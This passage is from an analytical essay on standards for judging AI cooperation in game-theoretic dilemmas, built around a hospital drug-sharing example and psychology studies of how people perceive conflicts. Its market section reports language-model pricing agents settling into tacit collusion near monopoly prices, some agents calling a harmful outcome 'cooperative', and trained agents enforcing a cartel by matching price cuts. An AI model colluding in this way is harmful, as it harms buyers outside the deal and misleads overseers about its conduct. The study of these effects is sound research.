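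The best-reply standard seems to depend less on the choice of game once judges know what the other agent did. Hospital B kept its reserve. Keeping is the best reply to that in every game but Chicken, so judges who saw a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Deadlock would all mark A's choice to keep as correct. If B had shared, only the judges who saw a Stag Hunt would have objected to A keeping.

Surviving disputes is not a sufficient reason to adopt a standard, because a rule that keeping is always correct would survive every dispute.

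### When taking turns is better than sharing

The welfare verdict can also depend on the sizes of the payoffs, as it did in GT-HarmBench's Chicken scenarios. Of the three games in which sharing can be correct by joint welfare, only the Stag Hunt is safe from this, since both agents get their best outcome when both share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both sharing gives more than only one sharing if

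2R > T + S

Another way to write this is R − S > T − R. Suppose B is going to share. By sharing too, A raises B's payoff from S to R and lowers its own from T to R. The condition therefore requires that A's sharing benefit B more than it costs A. In the hospital Prisoner's Dilemma, sharing gives B 3 and costs A 2, so the condition holds. It fails in the earlier variant with T at 7, where sharing costs A 4 and still gives B only 3. (Deadlock has its own version: both keeping gives the highest total only if 2P > T + S.)

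When the condition fails, the two hospitals can do better than always sharing. Suppose T is still 7 and the same decision comes up every night. If the hospitals take turns keeping, each gets 7 one night and 0 the next, an average of 3.5 a night, compared with 3 if both always share. An evaluator who counted every decision to keep as a defection would mark half of these choices as incorrect, even though taking turns is better for both hospitals.

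If they face the decision only once, they could toss a coin that both can see and let the winner keep, which also gives each an expected 3.5. Even without a shared coin they can improve slightly on mutual sharing. If each keeps with probability q, independently of the other, each can expect

3(1 − q)² + 7q(1 − q) + q² = 3 + q − 3q²

This is highest at q = 1/6, where it comes to about 3.08.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers include the condition in the definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with "at least" in place of "more than". Two experts could therefore agree on every payoff and still disagree about whether a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. All 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas in GT-HarmBench meet the condition, so taking turns never has the higher total there.

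Adding payoffs also assumes that a unit means the same for both parties. If we multiply all of Hospital A's payoffs in the original Prisoner's Dilemma by ten, A's preferences don't change. But both sharing now totals 33, and A keeping while B shares totals 50, so by total welfare, A should keep and B should share. Cobben and colleagues argue that both players should get equal weight because their games are symmetric, which puts the players on a common scale. That defense is reasonable for two similar hospitals but much weaker for a large teaching hospital and a rural clinic.

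### People outside the game

So far we have counted only the two hospitals' payoffs. Suppose a small clinic has been borrowing spare doses from both, and will lose access if they pool their stock. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total payoff when both share is only 1 higher than the next-best total, so if the clinic loses more than 1 from pooling, sharing no longer gives the highest total. A's and B's best replies stay the same unless they care about the clinic.

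*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that better cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group and can undermine competition that benefits society. Price fixing is the standard example. Two sellers who keep prices high are cooperating by not undercutting each other, and their customers pay more as a result. In a model that includes only the sellers, this is mutual cooperation, but in one that also includes the buyers, it may be collusion.

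In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested how language models behave in such a market. Four simulated firms each sell one product that costs 1 to make, and they set prices at the same time. If every firm charges its best-reply price of 1.33, each earns 0.08 per period. If all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist owning all of them would choose, each earns 0.20. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and each rival's earnings drop to 0.08. For the sellers, this is much like a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

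Lee used cheap models from four providers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee told each model to maximize its firm's long-run profit and let it see the last 20 periods and its own short notes. The models could not communicate, and the prompt did not mention coordination or undercutting. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

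When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. The GPT firms earned less than they would have by competing because their prices drifted to an average of 2.62, so high that many customers bought nothing.

Lee also calculated the buyers' surplus, which is what the products are worth to buyers beyond what they pay. Adding it to the sellers' profits gives a total for everyone in the market:

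| Market | Profit of the four sellers | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive prices | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Monopoly prices | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Four Claude firms | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Four Gemini firms | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| Four DeepSeek firms | 0.44 | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Four GPT firms | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Claude ranks first and DeepSeek third if only the sellers count, but DeepSeek ranks first if buyers count equally. The sellers' payoffs are the same in both cases. Giving buyers more weight than shareholders would change the totals again.

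The word "cooperative" can also be misleading in the models' own notes. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half what it would have at competitive prices. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it was bad for both buyers and sellers.

These are small models tested in one artificial market with one prompt, and Lee does not expect the ranking of models to last. But *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports similar behavior in a pilot with the newer GPT-6-Luna, where two firms settled near the monopoly price in three of five markets and stayed above it in the other two.

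### Is it a cartel if nobody enforces it?

High prices alone may not show that sellers are colluding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that collusion has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. Tran and Yu (2026) use a stricter test in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, under which sellers are colluding only if they would punish a member who undercut the others enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

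One study tested whether pricing agents punish a rival's price cut by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price, and comparing the other firm's behavior in the two versions. Of nine language-model setups prompted to set prices without further training, only one punished the cut. The study also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. Training against a rival that copied its last price taught it to keep prices high but not to react when undercut. Training against a rival that cheated taught it to match price cuts. When each trained agent played against a copy of itself, both could earn the same near-monopoly profits, but only the agent that matched cuts could enforce them, and this happened in only four of nine training runs.

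These two markets look the same to an observer who sees only the prices. Buyers are affected equally, so the two markets rate the same under the wider welfare standard. A regulator has more reason to care about the difference, because breaking up an enforced cartel is a different task from correcting agents that have misunderstood their market. The software around the model may even be the cause. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full record of rivals' prices and set a new price each period. Agents that worked from summaries and updated their pricing only every 25 periods moved toward competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues do not use the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law.

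### Arguments for each standard

The case for best reply is strongest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where keeping the drug is better for A whatever B does. A needs to know only its own payoffs to see this. Tewolde and colleagues accept the usual conclusion that rational players ought to defect in a single round, unless some further arrangement or line of reasoning changes the problem. The payoffs should already include any concern A has for B's patients, so calling this choice selfish doesn't refute it. A's agent also works for Hospital A, whose own patients might reasonably object if it gave their drug away. But two agents who follow this advice get 1 each when they could have had 3 each, by their own values. In Chicken or the Stag Hunt, A can't use the advice until it has some idea of what B will do.

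Looking only at the worst case avoids the need to forecast what B will do. This makes sense if B may be hostile or if a mistake would be impossible to undo, but it can also be far too cautious. In the Stag Hunt, if B is 99 percent likely to share, A can expect 4.95 from sharing and 2.98 from keeping, yet the worst-case standard requires A to keep.

Joint welfare is attractive to a developer whose system may be advising both hospitals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both hospitals would prefer both sharing to both keeping, so both keeping is clearly a poor result even without comparing their interests. When one hospital gains and the other loses, their interests have to be compared, and maximizing the total may mean sacrificing one of them.

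That is where fairness comes in. Suppose the hospitals have agreed to run a joint stock and must each choose one of two systems for managing it. If both choose the first, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game with these payoffs to show how three respectable standards can conflict:

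| Standard | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Both choose the first system | 5 is more than 4 |
| Best result for the worse-off hospital | Both choose the second system | 2 is more than 1 |
| Highest product of the two payoffs | Toss a fair coin that both can see | Expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either system |

Here everyone agrees about the game, but the standards still give three different answers. If A's developer trained it to seek the highest total and B's developer trained it to seek the best result for the worse-off party, the two systems would choose differently and both hospitals would get nothing. Stastny and colleagues found that learning methods which usually produce cooperation failed in games like this one. Agents that could adapt to more than one standard cooperated more, but there was a trade-off between cooperating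 reliably and being hard to exploit.

Reciprocity is a different kind of standard because it judges a choice by what happened before it. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A tit-for-tat agent cooperates with others like it and gives exploiters a reason to stop. By this standard, keeping the drug can be correct tonight if B kept its reserve last night. Always sharing can even be a fault, because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, players who always cooperate leave others to take the losses that come with punishing those who don't. In a single decision between strangers, though, there is nothing to reciprocate unless each can find out how the other has treated somebody else. Reciprocity also doesn't protect outsiders. Tran and Yu's trained agents used a form of tit-for-tat to enforce their cartel by matching a rival's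 price cuts.

Choosing among these standards seems to be a value judgment itself, so calling a behavior "correct" partly reflects the evaluator's morality. Stastny and colleagues accept that people can reasonably differ about which welfare measure is fair. Using best reply as the standard isn't neutral either, because the evaluator has then decided that A owes B nothing beyond what A already cares about.

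The objection has limits. Stastny and colleagues also consider a game in which the parties can agree on payoffs of either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11. The second party would prefer 11 to 10, but the first agreement has the higher total, is less unequal and leaves the worse-off party with 10 instead of 1. No welfare standard that treats the two parties alike could favor the second agreement. An evaluator can therefore fault a system for holding out for 11 before deciding whether total welfare or equality matters more.

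## Do people see different games in the same situation?

The two pharmacists are fictional, but psychologists and economists have studied how real people turn conflicts into games. Their experiments address two questions that are easy to confuse: which games people use to picture conflict, and whether different people picture the same conflict differently. If half the participants draw a Stag Hunt and half draw Chicken, they may disagree, or they may have different conflicts in mind. Only disagreement about the same conflict makes it hard to score an AI system.

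### Four common pictures of conflict

In two of seven studies published in 2012, Halevy, Chou and Murnighan asked people to represent a conflict as a payoff table. More than 70 percent drew one of four games, although there are 576 ways to rank the four outcomes for the two sides. If they had ranked the outcomes at random, fewer than 1 percent would have drawn one of those four.

Three of the four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The fourth is Maximizing Difference, which has the ranking R, T, S, P. In the hospital case, its payoffs could be:

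| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **A keeps** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Sharing is A's best reply whatever B does, and is also correct by the joint-welfare and worst-case standards. GT-HarmBench would probably count this as a No Conflict game. A's only reason to keep is to come out ahead of the other hospital, which is where the game's name comes from. If B shares and A keeps, A gets 3 instead of 5 but ends up 2 ahead of B instead of level.

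In an interview with Krakovsky (2013), Halevy suggested that people return to so few games because they assume that they will do better if the other side cooperates, and that whatever matters to them matters to the other side too. Taken strictly, the first assumption means that T and R, the two outcomes in which the other side cooperates, both rank above S and P. T and R can come in either order, and so can S and P, which gives four rankings. The second assumption gives both players the same ranking, so there are four possible games, and these are exactly the four that most people drew. Deadlock is not among them because it ranks P above R.

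In the other studies, the game people thought they were in affected how much they cooperated, whether they used deception in a negotiation, and how their counterparts saw them.

Halevy, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *Mental Models at Work*, later reduced the four games to two questions. They asked people when they get their best outcome in a conflict, and when they get their worst. Each question allowed only two answers, and together the answers identify a game:

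| | Worst when I cooperate and they compete | Worst when we both compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Best when I compete and they cooperate** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| **Best when we both cooperate** | Stag Hunt | Maximizing Difference |

Of 413 people who answered online, 84 percent said their best outcome was mutual cooperation. They split more evenly on the worst outcome: 47 percent chose mutual competition and 53 percent chose being exploited. Two respondents picked at random would therefore agree about the best outcome 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but about the worst only 50 percent of the time.

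The question about the worst outcome compares S, the payoff from being exploited, with P, the payoff from a clash. If the other side competes, someone who most fears being exploited should compete too, and someone who most fears a clash should give way. But the questions were about conflict in general. One person may have been thinking of a boss and another of a sister, so an even split in the answers doesn't show that they would disagree about a conflict with either one.

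### When people invent their own conflicts

In *Constructing Conflict Templates*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Steinmann (2026) tested the four-game finding with fewer constraints. The 268 people in the analysis, whose average age was 27, each invented a conflict between two parties with two options each. They then imagined being one of the parties and judged how good the four outcomes would be for both. Steinmann registered the hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

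Only 34 of the 268 games (12.7 percent) had exactly the rankings of one of the four expected games, which is far above chance but also far below 70 percent. The share was low partly because many people did not rank the outcomes strictly. Among those who filled in payoff tables, 85 gave the same number to at least two outcomes, although they were instructed not to. Another 38, who ranked written descriptions instead, had used the same words for the two outcomes in which the parties choose differently, so they could not tell them apart when ranking.

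Steinmann therefore also classified the games by their strategic structure, meaning their dominant options and equilibria. This departed from the registered plan, but it let games with ties count. By this looser rule, 136 games, or 50.7 percent, matched one of the four:

| Game | Number of people | Share of all 268 |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 87 | 32.5% |
| Chicken | 24 | 9.0% |
| Maximizing Difference | 15 | 5.6% |
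| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 3.7% |
| Something else | 132 | 49.3% |

Steinmann compared the 50.7 percent with a chance rate of 4 in 78, or about 5 percent. That rate is probably too low because it counts each of the four as a single game, while a rule based on structure also includes games with other rankings. For example, games other than the Stag Hunt and Chicken also have two equilibria. People probably do favor the four games, but by less than the comparison suggests.

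The Prisoner's Dilemma is surprisingly rare in Steinmann's study, given that it is the most common game in GT-HarmBench. Half of the participants chose conflicts from daily life, where each side may well prefer to cooperate if the other does.

The answer format also affected which games people produced. Of the participants who filled in a payoff table for both parties at once, 50.5 percent produced a symmetric game, compared with 37.1 percent of those who judged one party's outcomes and then the other's. In the second group, the figure was 47 percent for people using payoff tables and 29 percent for people ranking written descriptions. The tables also led to more competitive games. Some of the symmetry in the 2012 results may therefore come from the tidy look of a payoff table rather than from people's beliefs about conflict.

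Individual groups differed even more. Twelve of the 38 people who filled in their own payoffs first drew Chicken, compared with 1 of the 41 who filled in the other party's payoffs first. These groups are small, and Steinmann's planned test did not find that the order affected how competitive the games were.

These results don't measure disagreement about a shared conflict, because each participant made up their own. Some wrote about relationships and others about politics, and the relationship conflicts were more harmonious. Someone who drew a Stag Hunt about a flatmate and someone who drew Chicken about a colleague might have drawn the same game for the same conflict. Steinmann recommends that future studies also use standardized scenarios.

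### The same conflict, seen by different people

Fischer, Avrashi and Givon, psychologists at the University of Haifa, used standardized scenarios in a study published in 2024. They wrote eight fictional conflicts and gave two to each of 141 people, most of them students, so 33 to 37 people read each one. In one conflict, two countries each own a natural resource that they can exploit only with the other's help. In another, a stateless ethnic group wants independence and a powerful country sees this as a threat.

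Each participant took one side in the conflict, described two courses of action for each side, and listed five consequences that each of the four outcomes would have for each side. They then chose a picture, rather than a number, to show how good or bad each set of consequences would be. One set of pictures showed jars with different amounts of sand, and another showed trees ranging from bare to leafy. An earlier group of 83 people had rated the pictures, so the researchers could turn each choice into a payoff.

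The researchers called a game "absolutely stable," or free of conflict, if both sides could get their best outcome at the same time. These games made up 61 percent of the total, but the share ranged from 42 percent for the stateless group to 84 percent for the two countries with resources. Fewer than 3 percent of the games resembled the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fischer and colleagues contrast this with the 22 to 32 percent that Halevy's team found in negotiation scenarios, and suggest the difference may come from the studies' methods.

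These shares give a rough idea of how often two people would disagree. In the conflict over resources, 84 percent of the games were free of conflict and 12 percent were of a type that includes Chicken, so two randomly chosen games would be of the same type about 72 percent of the time. In the conflict over independence, the corresponding shares were 42 and 36 percent, so two games would match only about a third of the time.

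The true rate of disagreement about the game could be higher, because the types are broad. Both the Stag Hunt and Maximizing Difference are free of conflict by this definition, so a reader who thinks the countries will trade only if they trust each other would count as agreeing with one who thinks trading is best regardless. On the other hand, the participants described the options themselves, so two people who drew different games may have been comparing different actions, in which case they didn't necessarily disagree about how good any given outcome was.

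### Disagreeing with oneself

A person who reads a conflict as Chicken today might read it as a Stag Hunt next week. If that happens often, some apparent disagreement between people comes from each person's inconsistency. To test this, Fischer and colleagues asked their 141 participants to repeat the whole task about a week later, and 121 came back.

The researchers devised an index of how similar two games are, with a maximum of 10. It compares each player's dominant option, the option with the best worst case, and the option that could lead to the highest payoff. It also compares the equilibria, the outcomes that no other outcome beats for both players, and how similar a player would have to think the other player is before cooperating made sense. A feature adds a full point if it favors the same choice in both games, or no choice in either. Otherwise it adds part of a point, depending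 on how likely the player would be to choose the same way in both.

Even unrelated games have some features in common, and pairs of random games scored about 5.3. The participants' scores were:

| Conflict | Games free of conflict | Similarity within a session | Similarity a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries with different resources | 84% | 9.28 | 8.37 |
| Ethnic groups of unequal strength fighting over land | about 75% | 8.64 | 7.47 |
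| A country and an indigenous group claiming the same land | about 75% | 9.09 | 7.43 |
| Neighbors needing each other's help with problems at home | about 75% | 8.82 | 7.30 |
| Two tribes fighting over territory | about 55% | 8.60 | 6.73 |
| A stateless group and a powerful country | 42% | 8.67 | 5.88 |
| A socialist community divided over ownership | about 55% | 8.73 | 5.34 |
| Supporters of a drug cartel and of the government | just over 40% | 8.72 | 5.24 |

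The scores within a session, which compare the two sets of pictures, are high for every conflict. But this is a fairly easy test, since participants had just written down the options and consequences and only had to choose new pictures. A week later, they had to think of everything again.

We can rescale the scores as Cohen's kappa does, by subtracting the chance score of 5.3 and dividing by 4.7, the distance from chance to a perfect score. On this scale, the match between the games people drew at first and those they drew a week later is about 0.65 for the conflict over resources and about zero for the conflict over the drug cartel. People's second picture of the cartel conflict resembled their first no more than a random game would have, so if two people drew different games for it, we couldn't conclude that they held different views.

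Fischer and colleagues point out that people were also least consistent about the conflicts they disagreed on most. This makes the differences between people harder to interpret. Perhaps the descriptions of these conflicts left too much open, so participants filled the gaps differently each time. Or perhaps they thought of new options in the second session, which would change the game even if their views stayed the same.

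Suppose a pharmacist who judges the hospital case twice gives the same reading 70 percent of the time, and two different pharmacists agree 60 percent of the time. The two disagree 40 percent of the time, but a single pharmacist's own readings differ 30 percent of the time, so only the remaining 10 points are evidence that the two see the case differently. To make this calculation for the fictional conflicts, we would need to compare different people's games using the same index. Fischer and colleagues compared each person's games only with that person's earlier games and with random ones.

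Changes over time in how people see conflict aren't always noise. Halevy told Krakovsky about a 12-week study of employees in which hostile treatment at work predicted how people thought about conflict at the end, even after controlling for what they believed at the start. Someone whose colleagues have taken advantage of them for three months has learned something, and their new reading of the situation may be more accurate than the old one.

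### Members of groups in a real conflict

As a doctoral student in Jerusalem, Halevy began studying how Israeli Jews saw the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which, unlike a fictional conflict, has facts beyond its description and people with a stake in it. In *Games Groups Play*, Halevy, Chou and Murnighan (2011) argue that members of the same group often see a conflict with another group as different games because they have different goals.

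Four studies that Halevy and other colleagues published in 2006 support this. Whether people saw the conflict as Chicken, a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma was associated with how religious they were, how strongly they identified with their nation and how they voted. In two of the studies, making people think about their need for security or for firm answers affected which games they endorsed. So a person's reading of a conflict can reflect what they want from it as well as what they know about it, and it can change within a single experiment.

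These differences can affect which strategy people favor. Halevy gave Krakovsky the example of a leader whose followers disagree about whether a conflict is Chicken or a Stag Hunt. Those who see Chicken may want to push the other side to the brink, while those who see a Stag Hunt may prefer to make concessions and build trust.

In *Subjective Game Structures* (2025), the Haifa team used their picture method with people on both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Between March 2019 and February 2020, they recruited 141 Israeli Jews at a university and 86 Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank who were visiting Israel. Participants named two opposing courses of action for each side and then judged the outcomes as in the earlier study.

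Independent judges first had to decide whether each participant's options amounted to cooperation and confrontation. They often couldn't tell, as when the options were a one-state solution and a two-state solution. The team dropped games in which the participant's description of the options didn't clearly fit that choice. This left 134 of the 282 games from Israelis and 150 of the 172 from Palestinians, so more than half of the Israeli games were missing from the analysis.

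Among the remaining games, 72 percent of the Israeli ones and 41 percent of the Palestinian ones were free of conflict. Another 22 percent of the Israeli games and 35 percent of the Palestinian games were of the type that includes Chicken. Hardly anyone on either side drew a Prisoner's Dilemma. Of the Israeli responses, 81 percent predicted that Israel would choose the more cooperative option, compared with 48 percent of the Palestinian responses.

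The Palestinian participants disagreed among themselves about as much as they disagreed with the Israelis. Going by the shares of each type, two games would be of the same type a little under a third to just over a third of the time if both were Palestinian, 37 to 39 percent of the time if one was Palestinian and one Israeli, and about 57 percent of the time if both were Israeli. Averaging hides the disagreement within each group. When the researchers averaged each group's payoffs, both resulting games were free of conflict, although most of the individual Palestinian games were not.

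Some of these differences are probably stable. Israeli participants whose options the team could match a week later scored 7.08 on the similarity index, well above chance but far from perfect. The comparison between the groups is less certain. The Palestinians were on average 12 years older, and those who could travel to Israel may not have been typical of people in Gaza and the West Bank. The researchers also note that the later war has likely changed both sides' views.

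### Mistakes about a game with known payoffs

In all these studies people supplied the payoffs themselves, so there was no correct game to compare theirs with. Devetag and Warglien (2008), in *Playing the wrong game*, ran an experiment that had a right answer. They told 68 students in Trento how two players ranked four outcomes, and asked them to represent both rankings by picking four of 16 colored squares. A darker square meant a higher payoff for one player, and a larger square meant a higher payoff for the other. The students had two minutes for each game.

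When the two players ranked the outcomes identically, 87 percent of participants were correct, and when the rankings were exact opposites, 78 percent were. Only 66 percent got Chicken right, and only 51 percent the Prisoner's Dilemma. In an earlier version of the task, people who could remember longer strings of digits tended to make fewer mistakes. Devetag and Warglien think that games mixing shared and opposed interests are hard because people have to hold two different rankings in mind at once, and that people often simplify such games by treating the players as pure partners or pure opponents.

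Afterwards, the students chose a move in each game as they had represented it. Devetag and Warglien examined 40 mistaken versions of Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 35 of them the student chose a best reply for the game they had built. Of the 23 students who had misrepresented the Prisoner's Dilemma, eight cooperated, and seven of those eight had good self-interested reasons to do so in their own version of the game. An observer who knew only the true payoffs might have thought they were generous or didn't understand dominance.

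The experiment suggests that careless judges could interpret the same situation differently even if they agreed on every fact. But the task was an abstract puzzle that involved sorting squares by size and shade. Its error rates don't tell us how often people make such mistakes about situations they understand, such as when a pharmacist judges whether a hospital would rather share its drugs or keep them.

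People can also understand the rules of a game and still think of it as a different kind of situation. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, had Americans play two games. In the dictator game, one person has 100 points and decides how many to give to another. In the trust game, both start with 100 points, the researcher doubles whatever the first person sends to the second, and the second decides how much to return. Detemple then asked the players what the games reminded them of in everyday life.

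Some people thought of giving to charity and others of investing in the stock market. When research assistants sorted the answers into broad areas of life, two randomly chosen people had thought of different areas 84 percent of the time for the dictator game and up to 88 percent for the trust game. Misunderstanding the rules did not explain the variety. People's associations were also related to how they played. Someone who sees a gift and someone who sees an investment could easily want different things from the same game, although associations don't specify payoffs, so two people with different ones might still rank the outcomes identically.

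### When people agree

There is also evidence that people can see a shared situation in much the same way. Columbus, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life*, collected 6,766 reports from 139 couples about situations they had experienced together over a week. The partners rated how much they depended on each other, how far their interests conflicted and which of them had more power. When both partners reported on the same situation, they largely agreed.

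Columbus and colleagues give the example of a couple deciding whether to clean their home. Both may enjoy cleaning together, or each may hope to rest while the other does the work. Partners who live together have plenty of chances to find out which is true, since they have seen how the other reacts to a dirty kitchen and can ask. Participants in the Haifa experiments, however, had only a short description of fictional people.

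People can agree on these ratings and still disagree about which game they are in. A couple could agree that their interests mostly coincide, for example, but disagree about whether one of them would rather clean alone or leave the home dirty, which is the difference between Maximizing Difference and a Stag Hunt. In most of the interactions, people's interests largely coincided, so the study is limited evidence of how two parties to a serious dispute would see it.

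### What about expert judges?

Most of the people in these studies took the role of one side, while the judges in an evaluation would usually be outsiders. But Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues found in *How do people think about interdependence?* that people both inside and outside a situation can reliably distinguish situations by features such as power, conflict and mutual dependence. Judges who can tell two situations apart may still disagree about which game each one is.

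None of these studies tested contested cases, which are cases that competent judges read differently after careful thought. Most participants were students, online volunteers or members of the public. About 59 percent of Steinmann's participants knew at least some game theory, but that is far short of professional expertise. The researchers did not give people a detailed file on a case, show them the reasons for other readings, or ask whether they would change their minds. An experienced pharmacist might know from practice whether a hospital would rather share than keep, and would be less likely to confuse two rankings.

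Expertise could also make disagreements last longer. Experts know more facts that could support a reading, and scholars have read the same historical crises as different games. Researchers could test this by giving several experts the same case on two occasions and comparing their readings with each other's and with their own earlier ones. They would have to decide how to ask for the readings, since payoff tables and written rankings led Steinmann's participants to draw different games.

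## What exactly do judges disagree about, and can evidence settle it?

Two pharmacists who call the hospital case different games may disagree about whether the doses would survive the journey, which they could find out. Or they may disagree about whether a small clinic's losses should count, which no facts about the drug will settle. To tell which kind of disagreement it is, they have to compare how each of them filled in the parts of the game, not just the names they gave it.

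### The options and the players

A small physical change can produce a different game. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) imagines two men in a rowboat who want to cross a lake to a hot diner. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, cooperation is easy, because either man would row alone if he had to and would join in if the other was rowing, to get home faster. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man rowing alone only turns the boat in circles, and the game is a Stag Hunt. Two judges who disagreed about which game the men were playing could settle it by checking how the seats and oars were arranged.

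The hospital agents have so far had only two options, but a pharmacist who has lived through shortages might think of another. Each agent could hand its reserve to a courier, who pools the two reserves if both arrive and otherwise returns them. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, an agent who uses the courier gets 3 if the other does too and 1 if the other keeps its reserve. An agent who keeps its reserve gets 1 in both cases. Using the courier is therefore never worse than keeping the reserve, so the dilemma disappears. Evidence can settle whether a courier was available that night, but not whether an AI system should have thought of one, which depends on how much initiative its evaluators expect.

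Judges can also disagree about who the players are. Hospital A's purchasing agent may lose a bonus if the drug runs out, while the hospital's doctors would happily run a joint stock. A judge who treats the agent as the player may see a Prisoner's Dilemma, while one who treats the hospital as the player may see a Stag Hunt. Both judges could be right about what the agent and the doctors want.

### What each agent knew

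Suppose the judges agree that A has the Stag Hunt payoffs, but B might be either of two kinds of hospital. One kind wants a joint stock and will share, and the other will keep its own stock no matter what. A does better by sharing only if the chance that B is the first kind is above the earlier threshold of one in three. A judge who thinks A's agent knew B as a reliable partner will recommend sharing, while one who thinks the agent had just heard that B was turning callers away will recommend keeping.

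Judges who review the case afterwards also know what B did, but A's agent didn't know that. Phone records and messages could show what information the agent had. For an AI system, the developer can often look up the exact text the system received, but it is harder to find out what the system concluded from it.

### How often they meet

The payoff tables describe one night, but a shortage that has lasted since 2023 lets the same two hospitals help or refuse each other many times. The earlier calculation for CoopEval's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also works for other payoffs. Suppose again that each agent shares until the other keeps, and always keeps after that. Let δ be the weight an agent puts on the next night relative to tonight.

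If both agents go on sharing, each gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

An agent who keeps tonight gets T once, and P every night after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Sharing is at least as good if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the hospital Prisoner's Dilemma this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, the same threshold as in CoopEval.

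Let δ be 0.75, and suppose that each agent chooses one policy for the whole shortage, either this retaliatory one or always keeping. Two retaliators share every night and get 3/0.25 = 12 each. Two agents who always keep get 1/0.25 = 4 each. If a retaliator meets an agent who always keeps, the retaliator gets 0 on the first night and 3 from all later nights, for a total of 3, while the other agent gets 5 and then 3, for a total of 8.

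| | B shares until A keeps | B always keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares until B keeps** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **A always keeps** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Two judges can agree about the payoffs on every night and still name different games, because one is looking at a single night, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the other is looking at the whole shortage, which is a Stag Hunt.

Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same disagreement in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where Hobbes replies to a "Foole" who thinks that breaking an agreement can be reasonable. On Skyrms's interpretation, Hobbes thinks the Foole reasons well enough but has misidentified the game, because he ignores how other people will treat a known cheat. Skyrms adds that the prospect of future dealings only turns one problem of cooperation into another, since a Stag Hunt still requires trust. In the table above, A does better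 by starting to share if the chance that B is a retaliator is above one in five. If δ were 0.6, that chance would have to be above one in two.

Experiments confirm that repetition matters but doesn't guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. The participants played several repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each ending at random. By the seventh, 49 percent cooperated in the first round if the payoffs and δ allowed cooperation in equilibrium, compared with 14 percent if they didn't.

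People also needed practice before they responded strongly to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising that chance (δ) from about 0.1 to about 0.9 would increase cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first repeated game and 61 points in the fifteenth. An observer who watched only beginners might conclude that the prospect of future rounds hardly mattered.

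Reducing the shortage to two policies also hides the fact that repeated games usually have many equilibria, which favor different players. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes this problem. Hospital A could share two nights out of three and threaten to stop completely unless B shares every night. A would then average 3.67 and B 2, which is still better for B than the 1 it gets when both keep. The threat can work if the future matters enough to both. A judge who notices this may regard the case mainly as a dispute over how much each hospital should share.

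A reviewer of the post applied its argument to five examples from Wikipedia's page on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reviewer thought climate negotiations, personal relationships and the nuclear arms race were better described as bargaining over which equilibrium to choose. Advertising by rival companies still looked like a Prisoner's Dilemma, because outside rules limit what the companies can say to each other. An athlete's choice about doping looked like a Prisoner's Dilemma with a referee, but agreeing on the referee's rules looked like bargaining. This is one reader's opinion, but it shows how a label can depend on the time span and on whether the players can talk.

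### What each agent wants

Disagreements about payoffs can concern what will happen to each hospital or how much each agent cares about it. Suppose the judges agree that the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs correctly describe the benefits to each hospital. One of them thinks that each agent also cares about the other hospital's patients, and adds w times the other hospital's payoff to the agent's own:

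| Outcome for A | Benefit to A's hospital | A's payoff with concern for B |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps, B shares (T) | 5 | 5 |
| Both share (R) | 3 | 3 + 3w |
| Both keep (P) | 1 | 1 + w |
| A shares, B keeps (S) | 0 | 5w |

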